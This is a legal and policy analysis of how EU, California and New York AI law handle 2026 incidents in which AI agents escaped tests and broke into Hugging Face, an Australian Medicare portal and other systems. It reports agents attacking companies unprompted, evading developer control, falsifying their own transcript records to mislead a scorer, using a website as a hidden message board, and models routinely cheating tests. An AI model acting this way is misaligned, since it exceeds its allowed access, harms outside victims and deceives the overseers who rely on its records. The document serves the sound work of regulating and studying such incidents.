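The second case began earlier but came to light later. On 18 June an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia got into parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government says those parts were not public. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI and the government agreed there was no evidence of access to patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the model had written files to an internal server, but investigators had not confirmed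 this when he announced the breach in September.

OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review earlier training and evaluation activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch, puts the number of government systems involved at four. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Albanese thought the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

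| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–12 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learns of it | Exact date not public | Mid-August |
| Victim learns of it | Detects it independently | Email sent 10 September, read 11 September |
| Authorities learn of it | European Commission, before OpenAI's announcement; law enforcement, date not public | Services Australia by that email; Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September |
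| Public learns of it | 16 July from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |

Anthropic disclosed its own case on 30 July. Some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

### The two cases under EU law

The table covers each part of the definition in turn, on the assumption that the Act applies to a model still in internal testing. The next section discusses whether it does.

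| Part of the definition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or malfunction of an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| (a) Death or serious harm to health | None reported | None reported |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | None reported | None reported |
| (c) Breach of EU fundamental-rights duties | Possible, if the agents took personal data | Unlikely, as the data were Australian and apparently only statistical |
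| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable, but known losses are small | Weak, unless the model damaged the server |
| The Code's five-day category (serious cybersecurity breach) | Yes, on the broad reading | Probably, on the broad reading |

The Hugging Face attack therefore may not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, even though hundreds of agents attacked another company without anyone telling them to. The most promising argument that it does concerns personal data, since EU data protection law exists to protect a fundamental right. But in July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken information about customers or partners. A provider might also object that the data protection duties belonged to Hugging Face, the victim.

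The Code makes reporting much more likely, because it lists a cyberattack as an example of a serious breach and OpenAI is a signatory. If OpenAI first connected the attack with its test on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its statement, the five-day reporting period would have ended on 21 July, the day OpenAI went public. The report was due sooner if OpenAI made the connection before 16 July.

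The Medicare breach fits the definition less clearly. The definition has no explicit territorial limit, so harm in Australia could count, but the model seems to have done little harm of any listed kind. Whether the breach was "serious" in the Code's sense is also debatable. The model got into government computers, which most people would call serious, but it apparently obtained only file names and some statistics.

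### The two cases under SB 53

| Kind of critical safety incident | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised access to model weights, causing death or injury | No injury reported | No injury reported |
| 2. Harm from a catastrophic risk | Far below the required scale | Far below the required scale |
| 3. Loss of control, causing death or injury | No injury reported | No injury reported |
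| 4. Deception of the developer | Disputed | No public evidence of deception |

OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but that makes no difference here because nobody was hurt. The only real dispute is over the fourth kind of incident. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) analyzed this kind in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the Hugging Face attack might meet some of its conditions, but that it was far less clear that it met them all.

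They first considered deception. At the time, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had only used every means they could find to complete the task. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that the agents had done extensive research on how to falsify their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts examined contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. This looks like deception, but its purpose was less obviously to subvert OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", because the agents wanted to mislead a scoring program that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. However, a developer also relies on those records to monitor its agents, so the condition is at least arguably met.

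The next condition excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. This exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking skills on set tasks. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had designed it to elicit deception or an attack on a real company, and they thought this condition was arguably met.

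The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy. A court could reasonably rule either way on it. The attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But SB 53 counts unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and the agents had done both.

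Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published evidence that the agents had falsified records. That evidence strengthens the case on deception more than the case on the last condition, so Snow's conclusion may still be correct.

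The Medicare breach fails for a simpler reason. OpenAI missed it for about two months, but there is no public evidence that the model deceived anyone to hide it.

### What the authorities have received

OpenAI and Anthropic informed the European Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public", an official said on 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies were going to provide more information, and the Commission would consider whether to follow up more formally.

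When the companies informed the Commission, it could not yet fine them for staying silent, but the duty to report already existed and both had signed the Code. The official also didn't say whether the companies had filed initial reports under the Code or had simply got in touch, so their briefings don't prove that either company regarded its case as a serious incident. The Commission also may not have heard about everything. Mission Local cites a later Reuters report that tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had taken over a German website.

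Snow's testimony suggests that OpenAI had no duty in California to report the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which ones. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

As of early December 2026, no incident report filed under either law was public. Both systems keep reports confidential, so companies may have filed some. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a year had few incidents or companies reported few of them. California's first yearly summary should help a little, at least by showing whether Cal OES has reviewed any reports.

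### When the deadline starts

New York's rules are stricter about time. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second trigger prevents a developer from postponing the deadline until it has finished investigating. New York also has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger and a clause on equivalent federal rules. Unlike California, it requires developers who use that clause to send the state copies of their federal reports.

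The Medicare case shows how much these differences could matter. The exact day OpenAI discovered the breach is not public, but suppose it was 15 August and the breach had qualified for reporting under all three sets of rules. A report would have been due on 18 August in New York, 20 August under the Code and 30 August in California. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 26 days after the assumed discovery.

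Those reports would have gone to the AI Office or a state agency, not to Australia, and neither law's incident rules give victims a general right to hear from the developer. The deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they would not have covered the two months before OpenAI noticed the breach, and they can give a company a reason not to look too closely. The Code tries to counter this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and business customers to report problems. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but lets them choose the method.

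New York's faster deadline wouldn't have made the Hugging Face attack more clearly reportable, because the state has adopted California's definition. Its original bill was broader. According to the legal news site Mondaq, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, less than four months before the attack. That version brought key definitions into line with California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

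### Should near misses count?

A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Neither law has a general requirement to report near misses. The Code mentions them only as information to include in a report on a serious incident, and SB 53 covers them only when they fall under its category for deception.

Arnold and Llerena argue that this defeats the purpose of reporting. If an AI model kills dozens of people, the government will find out without a report. A report is most useful when the authorities wouldn't otherwise know, which is usually before anyone has been hurt. Arnold and Llerena also point out that under SB 53 a developer has to judge whether an event demonstrates increased catastrophic risk before it has to report, although this is one of the things an investigation should establish. The legislature's findings in the preamble to SB 53 support their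 argument, because they state that incident reports help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, and a capability can emerge without injuring anyone.

This matters especially for graduated enforcement, because a regulator that learns of a problem only after a death can no longer begin with a mild measure and may have to justify a severe one quickly.

The main argument against a wide definition is that it would overwhelm the authorities with reports. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the legislature did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI developer. The worry is reasonable, because AI models constantly misbehave in small ways. METR had already found that they routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments alone. If every attempt to cheat counted as a near miss, one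 company could generate thousands of reports a week, and an official might easily overlook an important one.

A broad duty could also discourage testing. Developers find many of these problems through tests they choose to run, and a company that must report every bad result may run fewer or gentler ones. Wijk and colleagues similarly acknowledged in their report that harsh findings might make companies less willing to let outside researchers investigate, and that this concern had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

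Both objections are strongest against a duty to report everything promptly and in detail, which few people propose. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report most events periodically, sometimes in aggregate, and only the most severe ones rapidly. If a full report would distract from dealing with an emergency, the company could send a brief notice first and the details later. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting by testing less. The Decoder reports that METR favours a similar division, in which companies log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

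The summer's cases suggest that developers could be required to report whenever their models gain unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. This trigger would be fairly easy to apply because it is mostly a question of fact and doesn't depend on what the model intended or how likely a catastrophe has become. It would have covered the intrusions into Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the three companies that Anthropic's models entered. It would exclude ordinary cheating that stays inside a test. Even the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges in its suit against OpenAI would be a manageable number of short reports. The trigger would still miss some dangerous events, such as a model giving useful advice on a biological weapon to someone who never acts on it, so it could only supplement the existing categories.

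SB 53 has another channel through which near misses might be reported. Large developers must regularly send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and their frameworks must address the risk that a model will get around oversight. A candid summary for the third quarter of 2026 would almost certainly have to mention the Hugging Face attack. But the duty covers only assessments, so a company that doesn't assess an incident doesn't have to include it.

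OpenAI, which fought the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, has now asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes the vetoed one would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Newsom's office responded to such criticism by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and Cal OES can't widen that definition by regulation, so any change to it will have to come from the legislature.

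## How far each law reaches before a model is released

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test. OpenAI's technical report on the attack, which Andrš quotes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026), found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". The intrusions by Anthropic's models also happened during tests. A law that applies only once a model is on sale may not cover these incidents.

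The period before release can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public, as Pistillo notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The models developers keep for themselves are often their most capable. A regulator that must wait for release also loses its best chance to use mild measures, because a developer can change a model more easily before customers depend on it.

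### The argument that the AI Act starts at the market

The case for a narrow reading has five premises, all from the articles that the European Union adopted in 2024.

1. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. AI systems, the finished products, have a second trigger called "putting into service", which includes a company's own use. Article 2 doesn't mention this trigger for models.
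2. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company that runs a model in its own test environment has supplied it to nobody.
3. The duties fall on providers, and a provider both develops a model and places it on the market. Until the release, the developer is not yet the provider of that model, even if it already sells a dozen others.
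4. The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An unreleased research model is therefore not a general-purpose model in the legal sense, whatever it can do.
5. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.

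Recital 97, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, supports the argument by stating that providers' duties should apply "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market".

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, defended this view in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). He said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", a remark reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, and he thought the drafters never foresaw such escapes.

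Article 2(8) makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose that the company runs to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. The exception fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, even though the agent reached the live internet, because OpenAI meant to keep its hacking test sealed off. It would fit a planned trial with outside users much better.

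Article 2(6) separately excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Unlike Article 2(8), this exclusion still applies after a model goes into use, so it matters most for models that a company keeps for its own researchers.

### The argument for the whole life cycle

The Commission takes a much wider view. It told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the main training run, in which a model gains its general abilities.

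The best support for this in the Act is the duty to notify the Commission of a large model, which can fall due before training begins. If nobody could be a provider before release, nobody could be required to notify the Commission that early, so the third premise of the narrow argument can't be entirely right. Defenders of the argument can reply that lawmakers may have wanted early warning of large models without wanting to supervise the tests.

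The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run, before and after release, as part of one life cycle. Smaller experimental runs before the main one are not included. The provider must assess systemic risks continuously throughout the life cycle, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions.

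Companies that signed the Code of Practice have promised something similar. In the commitment Pistillo quotes, they agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable". This gives the AI Office a practical way to raise testing with OpenAI or Anthropic. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the Act to activities the Act leaves out.

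Both documents also leave open whether the Act covers a model that will never be released. They explain what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act does cover, which, as Pistillo points out, is a different question. A developer that plans to sell its model in Europe would struggle to explain why the life-cycle duties shouldn't apply before the release, but one with no such plans can accept everything in the guidelines about life cycles and still deny that its model has one in the legal sense.

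The wider view is strongest when the model under test is a new version of one already on the European market. The guidelines count the provider's further training as work on the same model, so the company has already placed it on the market. The exemption in Article 2(8) no longer applies, because it covers only testing before that point. A model from a fresh pre-training run is a new model, even if the company sells it under the old name with a higher version number. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model was trained further or pre-trained from scratch, so the AI Office would have to ask the company.

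An anonymous Commission official offered another theory, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that the attack on Hugging Face met that condition. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

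It is hard to find a basis for the comparison in the Act. The rules for models apply when someone supplies a model, and an attack on a company doesn't supply it with one. The Act also covers some foreign AI systems whose output "is used in the Union", but that clause applies to systems rather than models, and Hugging Face was the target of the output, not its user. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around market release, and that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that a company is still testing. He also pointed to the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asked whether that defence should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should look at what the company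 did to prevent the escape.

The official's remark is also more cautious than the Commission's statement to Soares. The two are compatible if the duties exist from pre-training onwards and the AI Office chooses not to enforce them until a model is released. That would be a policy, which the AI Office could change without anyone's approval.

The Commission already acts as though the Act covers some testing. Soares reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library for programmers, and that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about the incident. OpenAI would not have owed that report if the Act didn't apply. The Commission also asks in its first formal requests for information whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain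 under human direction’*. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who was a lead negotiator on the Act, believes the legal powers are sufficient and that the AI Office mainly lacks political backing, money and expertise. But even he described the power to restrict or recall as applying to dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

### Models a company keeps for its own staff

Companies use unreleased models for ordinary office work, writing software and, increasingly, developing the next generation of models. Pistillo's main argument that the AI Act covers this internal use relies on the difference between a model and a system. Employees usually use a model through an interface, with tools and permissions, and that combination is an AI system. A company that supplies a system "for own use in the Union" puts it into service. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model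 into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The duties on models would then apply even though no customer has used the model.

Recital 97 exempts models used for "purely internal processes", provided that the processes aren't essential for a product or service offered to others and people's rights aren't affected. Under the next sentence, however, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) concludes from this that the exemption doesn't cover these models. On that reading, an accounting firm could use its own small model to sort invoices without becoming subject to the duties, but OpenAI couldn't claim the exemption for its most powerful research model.

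This would be close to decisive if recital 97 were an article. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, and Article 3 contains the definition that excludes research models before release. Pistillo also concedes that a very broad reading of "placing on the market" would erase most of its difference from "putting into service", a distinction the drafters presumably meant to keep. But he argues that excluding in-house general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then cover a company's weaker internal tools and leave out the most capable ones.

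The Commission's guidelines count some models that a company uses only in-house as placed on the market. Their examples include a model whose in-house use is essential for providing a product or service to outsiders, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that screens job applicants in Dublin would meet the second condition. A model that helps to train next year's chatbot might meet the first, although the company could argue that it would have been able to build the chatbot without that model.

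Location may also matter. If only employees in San Francisco use the system, its use is hard to call "own use in the Union". Pistillo suggests that the Act could still apply if the company passes the system's output to staff in Europe, for example if a team in Paris uses research produced by a model in California. But he accepts that nobody knows how a court would read the wording. A company that wanted to stay outside the Act could presumably start by not giving its European offices access to the model.

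Finally, a company might claim the exclusion for scientific research, since many in-house models are used for little else. Pistillo thinks the exclusion is narrow. The model must have been built specifically and solely for science, and recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither, so he borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year and treats scaling up production as product development. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would be exempt, but a model that makes training runs more efficient would not.

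The analogy is helpful, but a court might not adopt it. As Pistillo acknowledges, some pure science projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and scientific research under the EU's data protection regulation is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. A developer would cite that regulation, but it would still have to show that science was its model's only purpose, which is difficult if the same model also writes code for the company's products.

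### SB 53 and internal use

California avoided most of this dispute by mentioning internal use in SB 53. The law defines a frontier model by how it is trained and does not require that anyone sell it, so it can cover a developer that is still training a model. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment".

A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe:

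- how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally";
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering by outsiders and its own staff.

The developer must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. Cal OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, so the public can read the framework but not what the developer finds when applying it.

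Smaller frontier developers have neither duty, though they must still report critical safety incidents that involve unreleased models.

A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. Giving outside experts access mainly to evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment. A company could therefore use a very dangerous model in-house for years without publishing a report on it.

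SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", so a developer might argue that a test is part of development rather than a use. That argument would be risky, because the law explicitly includes models that circumvent oversight, and developers are most likely to see this happen in tests. But the law sets no minimum for the number or thoroughness of a developer's risk assessments, so the summaries to Cal OES may contain little.

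### Three cases

The table assumes a model above both compute thresholds and a large developer that also sells models in Europe.

| Case | AI Act, narrow reading | AI Act, Commission's reading | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model in a test environment | Not covered | Covered if the company plans to release it in the EU; otherwise doubtful, unless it escapes and affects the EU market | Framework and incident reporting apply; no transparency report |
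| Model used only by the company's staff | Not covered as a model | Covered if the use is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the EU; arguably also if EU staff use it within a system | Framework, summaries to Cal OES and incident reporting apply |
| New version of a released model | Arguably not covered until its own release | Covered, if it comes from the same pre-training run | As above, plus a new transparency report on release if the changes are substantial |

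The unreleased test model is the hardest case for the AI Office, partly because its authority can depend on the company's plans, which make no difference in California. Suppose a model attacks an outside company during a test in July. If the developer releases it in Europe in November, the July test was part of the life cycle of a model on the market, and the AI Office can ask what went wrong. If the developer cancels the release, the AI Office loses that basis for asking. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares the practical difficulty is that providers can say they have shut down one model and are using a different one.

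OpenAI's internal research model could belong in either of the first two rows, depending on whether staff also used it for their work. The Commission would have a much easier case about any of the other agents in the Hugging Face attack that ran on a version of a model OpenAI already sold in Europe.

The AI Office's authority is clearest in the third row, which probably covers much everyday testing because companies update their models often. SB 53 is slightly looser here. It requires a new transparency report only for a "substantially modified" version, and each developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

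### What the courts have yet to settle

As of early December 2026, no EU court had ruled on any of these readings of the AI Act. The most consequential question is whether a developer can count as a model's provider before releasing it, because all the duties depend on the answer. A court would also have to decide whether successive versions are one model, as the guidelines assume, and whether in-house use by staff in Europe amounts to placing a model on the market. The Commission's least secure position is that an escape brings a model within the Act. A court could leave the boundary of scientific research undecided until a developer relies on it in a case.

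Such a ruling would probably come only if a provider challenged a Commission decision, such as a fine for refusing to answer questions about a test. Companies have reasons to avoid such a challenge. Answering takes little effort, refusing would look bad after the summer's break-ins, and losing would confirm the Commission's reading of the law for everyone. The AI Office may therefore be able to ask about testing for years without a ruling on whether it has the right to. An order stopping a company from using its own unreleased model is far more likely to be challenged in court.

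California's open questions are smaller. No court has decided what counts as internal use, when that use becomes extensive, or how long a reporting schedule can be and still be reasonable.

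## Demanding information from developers

The mildest step the AI Office can take is to ask a provider how it tests and protects its models, and it has done so often since August 2026. It can ask in informal talks, in a structured dialogue or through a formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act. Only the formal request obliges the provider to answer.

### Talking first

The AI Office held its first technical compliance dialogues in the year before August 2026. Providers sent it information, and the two sides discussed how providers could better assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Act doesn't mention these talks, so they have no prescribed form, deadline or end. Shortly before its powers took effect, the AI Office said it would continue and "if anything, intensify" them, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

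Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows, but doesn't require, the AI Office to start a structured dialogue with a provider before formally requesting information. It sets no time limit for the dialogue and doesn't require anyone to keep minutes. The dialogue's main effect is probably to warn the provider that a formal request may follow. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a structured dialogue, so outsiders can't tell whether it differs much from the informal talks.

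| | Technical compliance dialogue | Structured dialogue | Article 91 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the AI Act? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must the provider answer? | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline | None | None | Set in each request |
| Fine for a false answer? | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

### What a formal request involves

The Commission can ask for the documents that providers must keep anyway, such as technical documentation and records of adversarial testing. It can also ask for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Each request must state:

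- its legal basis and purpose;
- what information the provider must supply;
- how long the provider has to answer;
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The Commission can request information under Article 91 without evidence that a model is dangerous or that its provider has broken a rule. It can ask a company with a clean record the same questions as one whose AI agents have just carried out a hack. It can only ask for relevant information, so it couldn't ask what a company pays its executives.

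At the scientific panel's request, the Commission may also ask a provider for information the panel needs for its work. The panel must give good reasons, and the demand must be necessary and proportionate.

A provider's lawyers may respond to an information request on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they write. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for giving a false or incomplete answer or for failing to comply with the request.

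In practice, a provider that doesn't answer a request seems to get a second chance. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August 2026, explains that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a new one, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores the second. The title of the August requests, "Simple request for information", also suggests this. In EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, a company that receives a "simple" request risks a fine only if it answers falsely. The Commission can punish a failure to answer only after it has made a formal decision requiring an answer. Article 91 of the AI Act doesn't make this distinction. It requires that the provider "shall supply" the information, so a provider that ignored a simple request would be relying more on the Commission's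 usual practice than on the law.

A case under the Digital Services Act suggests how long this process might take. On 14 March 2024, the Commission asked Microsoft about risks from the generative AI features in its search engine, Bing. Nine weeks later, on 17 May, it sent a legally binding request with a deadline of 27 May (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). If the AI Office works at a similar pace, a provider could stall for more than two months before risking a fine for not answering.

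Article 91 doesn't require the Commission to close a request by telling the provider that its answers were satisfactory, and the Commission can ask for more information whenever it needs to. The lack of a closing step matters less than it would for a harsher measure, because a provider that has answered has nothing further to do. But it also leaves the provider without an official finding that it did nothing wrong.

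### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them in an interview with Euractiv two days later. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says these first requests were less simple than their title suggested. On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

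Accounts differ on what those companies had to answer. Euractiv describes two sets of questions sent in the same week, one about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models and one about copyright to more than 30 companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, mentions more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia without dividing them into groups. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story in Dunya News, describes all of the 30-odd companies answering questions about safety and security in August and about transparency and copyright later.

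Euractiv's version is the most likely. It is based on an interview with Virkkunen in the week of the requests, and it fits Mätzler's report that only providers of models with systemic risk received the extra questions about their heavier duties. Cornelißen reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier also described two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. The Reuters story is also less accurate about fines, citing a maximum of 7% of turnover that applies to banned uses of AI, not to general-purpose models.

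Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about how companies stop "humans or AI" from stealing a model. The questions covered cybersecurity and the physical protection of infrastructure. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Following up unanswered informal questions with legally binding ones is an ordinary example of graduated enforcement.

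Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the security questions to every provider, because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. She later confirmed to Reuters that Chinese companies had received requests too. The Commission has not published the list of recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were on it. So the companies with the best-known incidents may not have had to answer formal security questions in August.

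The deadlines are not public either, although every request must set one. On 9 October Virkkunen told Reuters that she was assessing the responses, so at least some companies had answered within 46 days.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In September the Commission still wouldn't say whether it had sent formal requests to OpenAI or Anthropic, only that it was in close contact with both. On 9 October the German news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) stated that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies after the cyberattacks by their models. Euronews reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient.

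Official confirmation came on 25 November, in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about:

- every instance in which their models had breached containment;
- whether any of these had affected the EU;
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

The demand for every instance is the most valuable of these. A voluntary account can concentrate on incidents the press already knows about. A company that leaves an incident out of a formal answer risks a fine for incomplete information, even if nobody could prove that it should have reported the incident at the time. The question about effects on the EU would help the Commission if a company argued that the Act doesn't cover testing.

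Virkkunen's speeches in October were less specific. On 9 October she opened a special meeting of the scientific panel, which the European Commission had called to discuss loss of control and related technical developments, according to its page on the panel. Constantin reports that she told the experts the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics, the first of which was security. Speaking in Dublin on 14 October, she listed the topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" and named no companies. These topics match the August questions much better than the questions about breaches of containment, although Bot Mutiny treats the Dublin speech as the disclosure of the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

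dpa-AFX reported the demand on the day of the special meeting, but the Commission says the panel contributed questions to the requests after that meeting. The AI Office may have sent more than one round of requests, or the panel may have added questions to a request it was still preparing.

As of early December 2026, neither company had published its answers, and there was no public report of a missed deadline, a repeated request or a fine. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office updated the AI Act Advisory Forum, which includes commercial and civil society members, on 16 November. The office briefed the scientific panel on 23 November. The published accounts of those meetings don't include what the companies said or what the AI Office plans to do next.

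Risto Uuk writes that newsletter and leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Soares reports that Uuk called the August requests "a necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act. Uuk is right that the requests are not enough, because asking a company questions can make a model safer only if the company expects consequences for a bad answer.

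### Is it wise to start with dialogue?

One argument for dialogue is that it is faster. An official can informally ask a company's engineers a question and hear back the same day. A formal request needs a legal basis, a stated purpose and a deadline. The company can also be liable for an incomplete answer, so its lawyers will probably check every sentence.

One important benefit of informal dialogue is candour. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before its power to fine them began. A company that expects everything it discloses to become evidence against it has a reason to wait until disclosure is mandatory. Dialogue also gave the AI Office a year to learn how these companies work, and without that knowledge it would have written worse formal questions. Mätzler, who saw the talks from the providers' side, describes the AI Office's approach in that period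 as "very cooperative".

The drawbacks are easier to document. One is that the public learns very little. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used DseWiki, a website in the Austrian city of Graz, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier refused to say when it had arrived. Cornelißen points out that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it, and that without the date outsiders cannot judge whether the report was late.

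Dialogue can also cause delay. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and the first report of formal questions to the company came eleven weeks later. The Commission had the power to send such questions for almost ten of those weeks. It may have learned a lot from the voluntary documents, but it eventually found them inadequate.

Providers may also give vague assurances. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that they can simply say they have addressed the issues. The best evidence for his worry is that OpenAI failed to file a report on the RubyGems incident, even though it was already in contact with the AI Office. OpenAI might have mentioned the incident informally, but neither it nor the AI Office has said so. Outside researchers made the incident public in September.

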